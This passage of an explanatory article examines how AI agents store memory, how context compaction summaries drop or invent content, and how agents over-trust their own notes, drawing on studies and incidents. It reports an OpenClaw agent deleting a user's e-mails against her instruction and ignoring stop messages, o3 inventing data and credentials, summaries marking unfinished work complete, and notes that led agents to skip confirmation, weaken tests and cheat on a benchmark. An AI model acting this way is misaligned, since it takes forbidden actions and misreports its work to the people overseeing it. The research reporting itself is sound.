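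The pattern fits error reproduction, but other explanations are possible. Some rules may come up mainly in hard tasks, which would make both a parent rule and its descendant look harmful even if no error passed between them. The agent may also have seen a rule without following it. The appendix gives no group sizes, and Wang and colleagues say they have not verified these totals against the detailed logs.

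The appendix is more useful for showing where an operator can interrupt the loop. For a single new rule, the probability that it has a flagged parent, is itself flagged and enters the store is

q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the trajectories behind a new rule include one produced while the agent could see a flagged rule. If they do, α is the chance that the new rule is flagged too, and η is the chance that it is then stored anyway. With hypothetical values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, one new rule in ten would come from such trajectories, be flagged and still be stored. Excluding trajectories produced under a bad rule lowers q, and checking new rules before storing them lowers η. Discarding all guidance keeps every new rule out of the store, but bad guidance can still influence the trajectory that the harness keeps.

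### Three policies and their costs

*Storing everything* loses the fewest facts and needs no checking, but the agent can later retrieve an entry it doesn't need or repeat a bad run. Agents that kept both trajectories and rules had weak results, which suggests that good records don't offset the harm from bad ones in the same store.

*Storing only what passed a check* makes the memory depend on the quality of the check. When GPT-5.5 screened new rules before Qwen could store them, success on the shopping tasks rose from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. But when Wang and colleagues added screened rules to the design with temporary guidance, success fell from 56.0 to 44.0 percent, so rules that pass a check can still lower success. They also tested AutoRefine, which removes rules with poor track records. It did better than plain rule storage in one of six settings, tied in one and did worse in four, although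 it also retrieved and wrote rules differently.

*Storing only observations* means keeping actions, tool results and outcomes, and drawing new conclusions from them for each task. The extra reasoning did not raise the average number of model calls in these tests, partly because some agents finished in fewer steps. But trajectories are long, so the harness can show the agent only a few, and how many it shows affects success. With Qwen on household tasks, the success rate was 86.0 percent with one trajectory, 96.0 percent with five and 91.3 percent with ten. A trajectory may also contain the agent's explanations of what it was doing, so this policy doesn't keep out every unverified statement.

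For a long run, combining these options makes more sense than using any one alone. The harness can keep tool results in full, and the agent can record work as complete only after rechecking its effect. The agent should store a rule only if evidence other than its own account supports the rule. It still needs plans and provisional explanations to continue from one session to the next, but these can stay in the scratchpad, which the operator can clear when the task ends.

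### Do rules generalise where records cannot?

Raw records describe particular cases, and an agent that never generalises from them will learn little. The evidence partly supports this objection. Stored rules beat having no memory in all nine combinations that Wang and colleagues tested. In a separate experiment on 30 tasks in a simulated world of apps, correct rules raised Qwen's success rate from 23 percent to 40 percent. With incorrect rules it succeeded on 20 percent, about one task fewer than with no rules, perhaps because agents sometimes ignore the rules in their memory.

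However, an agent that discards its guidance still generalises. It does so for each task, knowing what that task is, so it can leave out whatever doesn't apply. A stored rule has to fit tasks the agent knew nothing about when it wrote the rule.

The objection is stronger when an agent needs more than a few trajectories to learn a lesson. A shop's seasonal sales pattern may be visible only across hundreds of days, and an agent that retrieves five of them won't see it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that discarding guidance loses the benefit of reliable rules. In *Closing the Feedback Loop*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar dilemma in changing environments, where outdated rules do harm but an agent that drops them loses what it needs when the old conditions return.

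The answer may also depend on the model. In the persist-or-discard comparison, storing guidance harmed Llama more than Qwen, the stronger model. Trajectories and rules together beat trajectories alone in only two settings, both with Gemma, the strongest of the three. Today's leading models are much stronger than any of these and may write better rules, but the experiments did not include them.

A rule can also come from someone other than the agent. If the supplier's terms promise delivery within two working days, the shop agent should write that down, and these experiments give no reason to discard it.

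## How to compact a long history, and what summaries lose and add

An agent can usually choose what goes into its notes. It has less control over compaction, which most harnesses start automatically when the history gets too long. The model that writes the summary must guess what the rest of the task will require. It may leave out something the agent needs, and may add a plan nobody asked for or a fact no tool returned.

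### The steps

1. *Trigger.* The harness counts the tokens in the context window and starts compaction when the count passes a threshold. Anthropic's *Compaction* gives a default of 150,000 tokens.
2. *Summarize.* The harness sends a model the history with a prompt that asks for a summary. Often this is the same model that does the agent's work.
3. *Rebuild the context.* The harness drops the old history. In its place it puts the fixed instructions, the summary and, in many designs, the latest exchanges word for word.
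4. *Continue.* The agent works from this shorter text until the window fills up again.
5. *Summarize the summary.* The next time, the model receives the previous summary and everything that has happened since, and writes one new summary of both.

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, describe the t-th compaction in a notation close to this:

Sₜ = C(P, Sₜ₋₁, Hₜ, Rₜ) and Xₜ = P ⊕ Sₜ ⊕ Rₜ

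Here P is the fixed prompt with the task, Sₜ the new summary, Hₜ the history since the last compaction, Rₜ the latest exchange and C the summarizing model. Xₜ is the agent's context after compaction, and ⊕ joins texts. Hₜ does not appear in Xₜ, so the agent can use the older history only through Sₜ, unless it can also consult files or a log. Because C uses Sₜ to write Sₜ₊₁, a statement that C adds once can reach every later summary.

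### When to compact

Compacting early keeps the context short but interrupts the work more often. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) timed two small open-weight models on a long series of questions. With a threshold of 16,000 tokens, the harness compacted 15 times, which took 51 to 62 percent of the running time. With a threshold of 96,000, it compacted twice, which took 9 to 15 percent. A newer version of Anthropic's compaction feature can reduce the wait by writing the summary in the background while the agent keeps working.

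A token count also doesn't reflect what the agent is doing. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search question whose answer, the Medusa mushroom, depended on four facts. A harness that summarized after every second search lost facts the model had already verified, and the model guessed "Morel Mushroom". In the paper's alternative, the harness regularly asks the model whether to compact. The model should compact when it has finished a sub-task, and wait when it is mid-derivation or stuck.

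On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, a small Qwen model scored 38.9 percent without compaction, 41.4 percent with summaries at fixed intervals and 45.5 percent when it chose when to summarize. The fixed schedule helped overall, but 40.4 percent of the answers that switched between right and wrong after a summary went from right to wrong. Written criteria for when to compact also mattered, since some models given only the tool and no guidance used it at bad moments and others never used it.

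It would be better to compact the shop agent's history after the bank has confirmed both refunds than between the request and the confirmation, when a summary could easily record the refunds as done. The operator still needs a token threshold as a fallback, in case the agent never reaches a natural break.

### What to ask for and what to exempt

Anthropic's default prompt is one short paragraph that calls for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." A developer's own prompt replaces it completely, so a new prompt that contains only an instruction to focus on code snippets omits the request for the state of the work.

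OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, is more prescriptive. The version that Min and Chen studied requires five headings: decisions, open to-dos, constraints and rules, pending user requests, and exact identifiers such as file paths and dates. Fixed headings make it harder to omit a whole category, and the harness can check them. If a heading or a required identifier is missing, OpenClaw retries the summary once, then cancels the compaction if the second attempt also fails. This checks the summary's form but not whether its entries are true.

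The prompt also tells the model to rewrite the previous summary rather than simply copy it. This removes outdated lines, but each rewrite can also alter the lines that remain.

The safest way to protect a piece of text is to exclude it from summarization. Harnesses commonly exempt the task and the latest exchanges. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the harness also keeps each tool call together with its result, so the agent never sees a call without its result. Exempted text takes up space in the context window, so the window fills up again sooner.

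Developers have to check what their harness exempts from compaction. With OpenAI's automatic compaction, tools that a developer added during the conversation remain available, but a developer who triggers compaction explicitly has to supply them again.

A harness can also let the agent save information before compaction. OpenClaw can run an extra turn in which the agent writes lasting notes to disk. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, by default compacts at 90 percent of the context window and warns the model to save what it needs, according to the institute's *Compaction*. Saving notes this way works only if the agent recognizes what will matter later.

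### What a summary loses

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked her OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that she had tried this for weeks on a test inbox. But her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process, Yue wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2026). The agent began deleting everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of e-mails to keep. Yue told it three times from her phone to stop, but it kept going, so she ran to the computer to shut it down.

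This is Yue's own diagnosis, and she did not publish the summary that would confirm it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports another user's theory that leftover instructions to be proactive had led the agent to act. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. Both explanations may be right, since the leftover instructions could have given the agent a reason to delete e-mails and compaction could have removed the rule against it. Compaction can't explain why the agent ignored the messages telling it to stop, because Yue sent them afterward. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, users pointed out that OpenClaw recognizes a plain "stop" as a command, but Yue had worded her messages differently.

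Still, the instruction was vulnerable because Yue had given it only in conversation, the part of the context that compaction replaces. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the full history stays on disk, so the instruction was probably still stored there while the agent was deleting e-mails, but not in the model's context. Afterwards the agent added the rule to its MEMORY.md file, which survives compaction. A harness that requires approval for each deletion would be safer still, because it doesn't depend on the agent remembering the rule.

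The weeks of testing gave false reassurance because the test inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction. A trial meant to show how an agent behaves on a long run should include at least one compaction, and preferably several.

#### Unstable summaries

Even several trials may not show what the next summary will leave out. Cim and colleagues gave four open-weight models histories of different lengths to summarize. When the history grew from about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens, the average summary grew only from 981 to 3,015 tokens, falling from about 48 percent of the history's length to 3 percent. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a "concise" one made little difference.

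The researchers also had each model summarize the same history ten times with the same prompt. They measured how much the summaries varied in length with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Depending on the model, it was 20 to 34 percent for histories of 4,000 tokens and 43 to 172 percent for histories of 96,000 tokens. Summaries of the longer histories were also less alike in meaning. Their average similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.47 to 0.62, compared with 0.65 to 0.83 for the shorter histories.

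These measurements suggest that an instruction may survive compaction in one run and be lost in the next, even when nothing else has changed. They don't show how many important facts were lost, since two summaries can differ and both be adequate, and the models tested were much weaker than today's best. Cim and colleagues propose cutting the history into blocks, summarizing each one separately and joining the results. The operator can then control the total length through the number of blocks. Blocks of about 4,000 tokens are short enough for the models to summarize fairly consistently.

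#### Lost qualifications

A summary sometimes keeps a fact but loses the words that qualify it. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes how o3, an OpenAI model in the AI Village, made up a placeholder name and password when it got stuck creating a Twitter account. Another time, it could not find the data it was looking for and stored "synthetic" data in its memory instead. Tekofsky suspected that o3 would forget that such data was invented as its memory was compressed, and found that it did this far more than the other agents in the Village.

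Tekofsky gives no counts, and one of the examples doesn't involve compaction. Starting from a fresh memory, o3 built a personal website for "Alex Doe", a person it had made up. So the tendency to invent comes from the model, but compaction can make it worse. If a summary drops "placeholder" from "account name (placeholder)", the entry becomes false. A tag recording where the name came from would help only if compaction preserved it.

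### What a summary adds

Min and Chen studied what compaction adds to a record. They first collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems. Of these, 21 included a request for decisions or next steps (18 for decisions, 17 for work still to do). To follow such a prompt, a model has to report the past and also work out again where the task stands and what should happen next. The agent later finds these conclusions in the same list as the facts.

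To measure how much of the summaries' content had a source, the researchers ran an agent three times on each of 90 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications. The agent and the summarizer were both GPT-5.6 Luna, and the harness used OpenClaw's compaction prompt. The runs produced 667 summaries with 26,881 entries. An automatic judge called Jev then looked for a source for each entry in the environment's output or the previous summary.

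| Section of the summary | Entries | No source found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4 |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1 |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0 |
| Open tasks | 2,600 | 67.7 |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1 |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9 |

The last two sections look worse than they are. The researchers did not count the user's instruction as a source, because it stays in view after compaction. OpenClaw puts the task at the top of the pending requests in every summary, so nearly half the entries in that section just repeat the task. Jev also tends to miss sources that exist, so all these percentages are upper bounds. The contrast between sections is more informative than the percentages, since the model copied identifiers from its sources but often had to make up the list of open tasks.

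The share of decisions and open tasks without a source fell from 54.9 percent in the first summary of a run to 29.6 percent in the third and later summaries. The drop is partly due to how a source is defined, since an unsupported statement in one summary counts as a source for the next.

However, only 20.5 percent of the unsupported decisions and tasks reappeared in the next summary. Each summary still contained about four of them, so the model kept writing new ones. The researchers matched entries by their wording and would have counted a heavily paraphrased entry as new, so the true share that reappeared may be higher.

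#### From summary entry to failed task

Of the 270 runs, 44 failed. Nine of these failures came from a faulty scenario whose official solution compared song lengths in seconds with workout lengths in minutes. In 29 of the other 35, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in a summary. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in what the environment had returned, 3 contradicted it, and 4 were supported by it.

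One task shows how small the change can be:

1. The user asks the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The agent therefore has to find out which titles the friend wants.
2. The agent finds a note with a list of movies.
3. The harness compacts the history. Under open tasks, the model writes, "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list by text message."
4. The agent sends Leslie every title in the note, including those that Leslie did not ask for.

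The entry has the right recipient and the right kind of content, but it replaces a condition with a simpler plan. Although the user's original wording was still in the context window when the agent sent the message, the agent followed the summary, perhaps because its instruction was more specific and needed no further work.

Fifteen of the 29 entries changed the meaning of a requirement in this way. Five added a deliverable that nobody had requested. After one refund, for example, a summary added a step to report the resulting transaction, and the agent submitted the transaction's number as the answer to a task that required no answer. Three entries contradicted the environment, for example by giving a wrong total for the payments to a roommate. The remaining six carried forward a choice the agent had made earlier or presented a partial result as complete.

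The 35 failures came from only ten scenarios, one of which accounted for nine failures. If we count each kind of failure once per scenario, 15 of 19 cases still followed a summary entry. Language models did the tracing, but two independent rounds agreed on every run about whether the agent had carried out an entry. Even when the agent followed an entry, it might have made the same mistake without the summary. Testing this requires removing the entries and running the tasks again.

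### Removing entries that have no source

Min and Chen's filter does this at every compaction. It splits the new summary into entries and searches the environment's outputs for passages that might support them. Jev then receives the entries, the passages and the previous summary. For each entry, it estimates the probability that the entry contains some information from those outputs or that summary and is not just a plan or an interpretation of the task. The filter deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The agent sees only the filtered summary, which also becomes input to the next one.

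The researchers tested it on 168 other AppWorld tasks and on 95 tasks in OfficeBench, which involves documents, spreadsheets and e-mail. They ran every task three times. In the table, the percentage before each slash is the result without the filter, and the percentage after it is the result with the filter.

| Tasks | Model | Average success | Solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.8 / 82.1 | 64.3 / 73.2 |
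| AppWorld | MiniMax-M3 | 74.8 / 78.0 | 55.4 / 62.5 |
| OfficeBench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.9 / 80.0 | 68.4 / 73.7 |
| OfficeBench | MiniMax-M3 | 84.2 / 83.2 | 74.7 / 76.8 |

Agents became more consistent in all four settings, though the smallest gain was two tasks out of 95. The filter removed 13 to 21 percent of the entries, and the judge cost less than two dollars per thousand tasks.

In one task, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as yes or no, so the agent should have changed one answer to no. Without the filter, the summary contained a decision to omit meditation, and the agent deleted the line in two of three runs. With the filter, Jev scored that entry 0.15, and the agent went back to the user's wording and got all three runs right. This is good evidence that the entry made the error more likely, although one run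 succeeded despite it. Unsupported entries don't explain all of the filter's benefit, though. Min and Chen looked at ten AppWorld tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna always solved with the filter and failed at least twice without it, and traced the failures to an unsupported entry in only four.

#### The limits of the judge

Jev is fairly good at telling supported entries from unsupported ones. Given one of each, it scores the supported entry higher about 90 percent of the time. But in a sample of about 300 decisions and open tasks, supported entries were correct only slightly more often than unsupported ones (92.2 versus 90.6 percent). The filter therefore deletes many harmless entries and keeps any wrong conclusion that refers to a real observation.

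It probably still helps because the agent can do without most unsupported entries. These restate or interpret a task that is still in view, so the agent can reread the original. It can't reread an account number from a deleted tool result.

The judge also discards useful material. In the same sample, it labeled only 64.2 percent of the supported entries as supported. In one AppWorld task, it removed a note that only newly registered people should receive a text message. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered this restriction from the task, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed in two of three runs. Replacing Jev with the model that wrote the summary gave worse results than using no filter in three of the four settings.

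The test conditions may not match those of a real deployment. The researchers forced compaction after only 2,000 to 4,000 tokens so that it would occur in short tasks. Every task also came as a single instruction that stayed in view. Yue's instruction came in the middle of a conversation, and a filter that accepts only tool results and earlier summaries as sources might have deleted it even if the summarizer had kept it. Min and Chen note that in such settings their filter would have to treat earlier user messages as sources, and they have not tested this. An operator can apply this kind of filter only to readable summaries, which rules out OpenAI's encrypted ones.

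### Training models to compact

Developers can also train models to write better summaries. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) showed how much the summarizer matters by changing only the model that wrote summaries for a model fixing software bugs. The bug-fixing model's success rate ranged from 49.0 to 55.5 percent, depending on the summarizer.

They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the choices behind successful attempts more likely. These choices include what the model writes in its summaries, so when it finishes a task after compaction, training reinforces both the summary and its actions. With compaction on, this training raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 59.8 to 66.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and from 21.3 to 26.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Z.AI, which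 develops the GLM models, has since used the method to train GLM-5.2.

Part of the gain comes from learning to work from summaries rather than from writing better ones. A model trained on compacted histories, with its own summaries left out of the training signal, reached 64.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified but only 21.7 percent on Terminal-Bench. Training the summaries as well made them longer and more detailed. A judge model rated their quality at 3.52 out of 5, against 3.30 for those of a model trained without compaction. Poor summaries still had familiar faults: a wrong diagnosis of a failed test, a temporary fix recorded as the final solution, or a claim that unfinished work was complete.

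A final success or failure is a weak signal about any one summary, because so much happens afterwards. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a more direct one. After each compaction, they compare the agent's behaviour with what the same model would have done with the full history in view:

D = Σ KL( π(· | compacted context, s) ‖ π(· | full history, s) )

The sum runs over the tokens of the agent's later actions, and s is everything since the compaction up to that token. π gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, with zero meaning they are identical. Training favours summaries with a low D. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 4.6 points higher on a web-research test and 4.3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than one trained on task success alone.

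This should discourage omissions and additions that change what the agent does next. But the standard is how the agent behaves with the full history, so if the agent misread a tool result before compaction, this part of the training favours a summary that preserves the misreading.

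## What happens when the agent reads its notes back

When the shop agent starts a new session, its context window includes the line "The supplier delivers on Tuesdays". The model may treat the line as true because it looks like every other fact in the context and comes without the evidence behind it or any sign of doubt. It is also probably the only information about the supplier in the context. In addition, language models tend to produce text that agrees with what came before, whether or not it is true.

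### When the note is the only account

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, measured the effect of a wrong record by planting one. Their system, built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, answered questions about long conversations from records it had written earlier. The researchers chose questions it answered correctly, changed the relevant fact in the records to a plausible wrong value, and asked again. As a control, they reordered the sentences in the same records without changing the facts.

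The system answered wrongly in 45 percent of cases after a distortion, compared with 2 percent after the control edit. It quoted the distorted record as evidence in 97 percent of the wrong answers, so a user who asked for a source would nearly always have received the false record.

The damage depended heavily on whether anything else in memory, such as another record or a stored image, still supported the right answer. The researchers also tested removing the fact instead of changing it.

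| Planted error | Other evidence in memory | Cases | Wrong answers after the error (%) | Wrong answers after the control edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | No | 75 | 71 | 3 |
| Distortion | Yes | 58 | 12 | 2 |
| Omission | No | 49 | 61 | 2 |
| Omission | Yes | 81 | 9 | 4 |

A distortion therefore added 68 points to the failure rate when the record was the only source and 10 when it was not. This strongly supports the idea that agents believe their notes largely because they have nothing to compare them with. But the errors were planted in a question-answering system, and an agent's own mistakes may be more or less convincing.

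*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested whether small Qwen3 models follow outdated notes when choosing an action, such as which meeting room to book. When an outdated note was the only source, the models followed it 92 to 100 percent of the time, which is hardly a fault because they had no other way to answer. When the prompt also contained the current value from a calendar, all but the smallest model ignored a plain outdated note. The researchers then made the note more persuasive, partly by giving it a newer date than the calendar entry. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, followed the most persuasive version every time.

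### Missing doubt and missing scope

Asterisk quotes a prediction by DeepSeek-V3.2, an agent in the AI Village: "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it." A model's forecast of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but experiments also suggest that what a note leaves out affects how far a model relies on it. When Hu and Ramachandran added a source and a date to each of two conflicting items, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 41 to 95 percent. Because the model used these details to choose between the items, a false date could easily mislead it.

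A note can also omit the circumstances in which it applied. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang and Fernández Fisac (2026) studied agents whose users had asked them to skip confirmation during minor programming chores. After reading notes from those sessions, the agents also skipped confirmation and checks in simulated high-stakes tasks. In another experiment, agents properly repaired outdated software tests, but their notes about the repairs later led agents to weaken correct tests. These notes also increased cheating on a programming benchmark, more so for the stronger Claude models. The errors came partly from notes that generalised too far and partly from how agents applied them, so writing the notes more carefully would not prevent every error.

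*Belief Memory (2026)* proposes keeping the doubt in the record. The agent stores several possible conclusions, such as rival causes of a failed request, and gives each a probability. New evidence raises the probability by a rule called noisy-OR, which in its standard form combines two pieces of evidence as

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two observations that each support a conclusion with probability 0.5 together give it a probability of 0.75. The rule for combining them assumes that they are independent, so an agent that entered repeated reports of the same failure, like Gemini 2.5 Pro's, as separate observations would still become too certain.

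### Does authorship matter?

The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that a model trusts a note because it wrote it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) showed models the same wrong claim under different labels. The models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was labelled as coming from an outside source than when it was labelled as the model's own thought. One of the outside labels was "memory", and it worked best in most of the mathematics experiments.

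Hu and Ramachandran also presented the same wrong item as a memory, a document or an earlier message. The three smaller models followed it more often when it was labeled a document than when it was labeled a memory, and the largest showed no significant difference. Models thus seem to treat a memory file much like any other reference text. An error may become harder to catch once the model has repeated it in its reasoning, because it then appears as an earlier message, the label under which models corrected it least.

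### Earlier mistakes in the context

A model may also repeat an error without treating it as evidence. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word and added its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurately the model performed the hundredth step, even though that step was no harder.

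Large models of the time, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at that step after an error-free history, but they too got worse as the errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to produce a likely continuation, and after a series of mistakes another mistake is likely.

The finding applied to models that answered immediately. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which the models could ignore because the dictionary and all the earlier words were still in context. An agent that starts from a summary usually cannot redo earlier steps from the original information, so reasoning protects it less.

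More elaborate errors can also mislead reasoning models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 of these models complete but wrong solutions to the problems they were about to solve. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the score of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, fell from 51.9 to 17.5 percent. GPT-5's score barely changed on that set (88.8 to 88.1 percent) but fell from 87.5 to 81.7 percent on another. Telling the open-weight models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. On an arithmetic puzzle, their new attempts still resembled the rejected one in structure. The wrong solutions came from a few selected open-weight models, so a model can be influenced by a mistake it did not make itself.

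*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the context contained mistakes by the user or the model, the losses were 38 percent in mathematics and 40 percent in coding. The size of the effect clearly varies with the model and the task, and GPT-5's small losses suggest that simple imitation is becoming less of a problem.

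### Records of finished work

Newer models still go wrong when a record misstates what has been done. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents in AppWorld just after a database change. They then independently varied whether the change was in the database and whether the tool's message in the history reported success or failure. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 took over and tried to finish the task.

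| State of the database | Success rate after a message of success (%) | Success rate after a message of failure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28 | 45 |
| Change present | 49 | 38 |

A false report of success lowered performance by 17 points. A false report of failure lowered it by about 10, partly, it seems, because agents repeated the work. In tasks where the step had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51 percent of runs after the false report of failure, compared with 4 percent after the true report. In the shop, this would mean paying the same refund twice. The researchers repeated the experiment with six more models. In seven of the eight models, all except GPT-4o-mini, the weakest, the effect of the message clearly depended on the state of the database.

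Imitation can't explain this pattern, and a second experiment gives more direct evidence against it. After an agent entered a wrong value in a planning grid, the researchers edited its history to show that it had entered the right one, but left the grid unchanged. The share of the next few unfinished entries that the agent got right fell from 50 to 44 percent, whereas it should have risen if the agent merely copied what it saw. When the researchers left the error in the history and added a truthful note with the correction, the share was 66 percent, compared with 51 percent for a note with no useful content.

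Models may treat the record as a list of finished work and not return to items on it, but that can't explain all of the loss, because nearly two thirds of it fell on entries that the edit had not touched. The messages in AppWorld also differed in more than whether they were true, since only the failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed. Most runs continued another model's history, so they resemble a handover more than an agent rereading its own notes.

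### False claims that survive rewriting

So far the false record stayed put while a model read it. In many harnesses the agent also rewrites its memory as it goes, which should give it repeated chances to notice an error. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, followed one agent whose memory changed at every step according to

pₜ = f(g, pₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here g is the current sub-task, pₜ₋₁ the previous memory, aₜ₋₁ the last action and oₜ the new observation. The agent was in a kitchen with an empty metal pot, but its memory recorded that it was in the bathroom and that the pot held an unknown substance. The next observation contradicted both claims. The agent corrected its location but kept the false claim about the pot.

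The claim about the pot stayed in the memory for several more updates, although each observation described the pot as empty. It then became vague and disappeared without being corrected. The agent had fixed the location error, but it came back later. An operator who checked the memory only once, just after the fix, would have had the wrong impression of both claims.

Choi and colleagues call the persistence of such errors self-consistency bias. They chose this run afterwards as an illustration, and the agent used a small model, so the case shows that a false claim can outlast contrary evidence but not how often this happens. They also tried four additions to the agent's training. The best one, training the model to predict rewards, raised task scores, but they did not measure whether it reduced false claims.

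### When agents catch the error

Agents sometimes doubt what they read. In the AI Village, they often notice within a session that an observation conflicts with what they thought they had done, and go back to the action log. Pakhomov and colleagues found something similar under controlled conditions. When the history contained a false report of success, agents sent the missing request again in 53 percent of runs, compared with 10 percent when the report was true. Many of them must have noticed some sign in the applications that the change was missing.

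A log helps only if the agent opens it. According to Asterisk, the Village's agents can now search their whole history but seldom do. They write down lessons for later sessions, then relearn them. An agent has no reason to check the log until something in its context contradicts a note. The agent would not have questioned the Tuesday line, for example, until a delivery arrived on some other day.

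### What a reader of notes can do

An agent can check the evidence for an entry before acting on it, but this works poorly if it looks only in its own memory. Jiang and colleagues had their system review its answers without telling it which ones were wrong, and it found no fault in two thirds of the distortion cases. One of their omissions shows why. A conversation had included the claim that a well-placed warehouse cuts delivery times by 20 to 40 percent, and the researchers replaced the figure in the record with "a significant amount". The system answered with that phrase, then judged the answer well supported because it matched the record. Even when told that an answer was wrong, the system mostly attributed the error to its reading of the distorted record rather than to the record itself.

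General instructions to double-check don't reliably help either. Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck their running totals at each turn. This helped some models early on, but they ran out of context sooner, and others made new arithmetic errors while checking. The instruction has to tell the agent to check something outside its notes, such as the supplier's order page.

Keeping a second source in view has better support, from experiments with both distorted records and outdated notes. The source has to be independent, because a summary copied from the memory file will repeat any errors in it. In Hu and Ramachandran's tests, marking the current item as authoritative also helped, making the two larger models less likely to follow an outdated note that looked newer. A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made matters worse.

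The agent can also write entries as reports of what it observed, such as "One delivery arrived on Tuesday 3 March; regular schedule not confirmed" instead of the broader claim "The supplier delivers on Tuesdays." None of these experiments tested this change in wording alone. The truthful notes in the planning-grid experiment came closest, but they also supplied the answer and appeared as messages from a user. Hu and Ramachandran separately rewrote false information in six styles, from encyclopedia entry to casual blog, and found that style changed how often models followed it by at most 19 points. Rewording may therefore do little to make a model sceptical, but it does preserve the date and the number of deliveries, which a later session would need to check the claim.

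## What errors in human records teach

A note such as "One delivery arrived on Tuesday 3 March" keeps a fact together with its origin. People often lose track of where facts came from too, both in their own memories and in the records they share, and researchers studied how this happens long before AI agents existed. Many of their findings apply to agents' notes, but unlike a person, an agent can have a complete log even though it remembers nothing outside its notes.

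### How people judge where a memory came from

Source monitoring is how people work out where a memory came from, such as whether they saw something, heard about it or only imagined it. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out a framework for studying it in *Source Monitoring*. According to Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, a memory usually has no label naming its source, so people infer the source from the memory's qualities. Colours, sounds and a definite place suggest a real event, while traces of deliberate thinking suggest an imagined one. People make mistakes because these qualities overlap, as when a dream is more vivid than some waking events.

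People also remember what they expect. In a 1981 experiment that Johnson and Mitchell describe, people waited briefly in an office and later remembered items, such as books, that had not been there. Gemini made a similar mistake when it searched for the Tea in *Pokémon Blue*.

Earlier work dealt with a narrower problem called reality monitoring, or telling thoughts apart from things perceived. In *Fact and fantasy*, Johnson, Taylor and Raye (1977) had students learn 36 words. Over ten rounds, the students saw each word two, five or eight times and had to recall it two, five or eight times. Twenty of them then estimated how often they had seen each word. Their estimates rose both with how often they had seen it and with how often they had recalled it. In a second experiment, recalling a word silently also raised the estimates, though less than writing it down. The students were partly counting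 their own output as input, much as an agent does when it treats its earlier reports as further evidence.

People can similarly mistake imagined actions for ones they performed. Goff and Roediger (1998), in *Imagination inflation for action events*, read people simple instructions such as "Break the toothpick" and had them carry out some of the actions. In a second session, the participants imagined doing various actions up to five times. The more often they imagined an action, the more likely they were to falsely remember doing it in the first session. An agent's record of completed work can go wrong in a similar way if "send both refunds" is carried from a plan to a progress note to a summary and becomes "sent both refunds".

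In a 1989 experiment, Alan Brown and Dana Murphy tested whether people mistake another person's words for their own. Groups of four students took turns naming examples of categories. Each student then tried to list only their own examples, and after that to add new ones that nobody had mentioned. The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014) quotes the results from a book by the psychologist Ronald Kellogg. In the first task, 75 percent of the students listed at least one example that was not theirs, and in the second, 70 percent repeated at least one earlier example as new.

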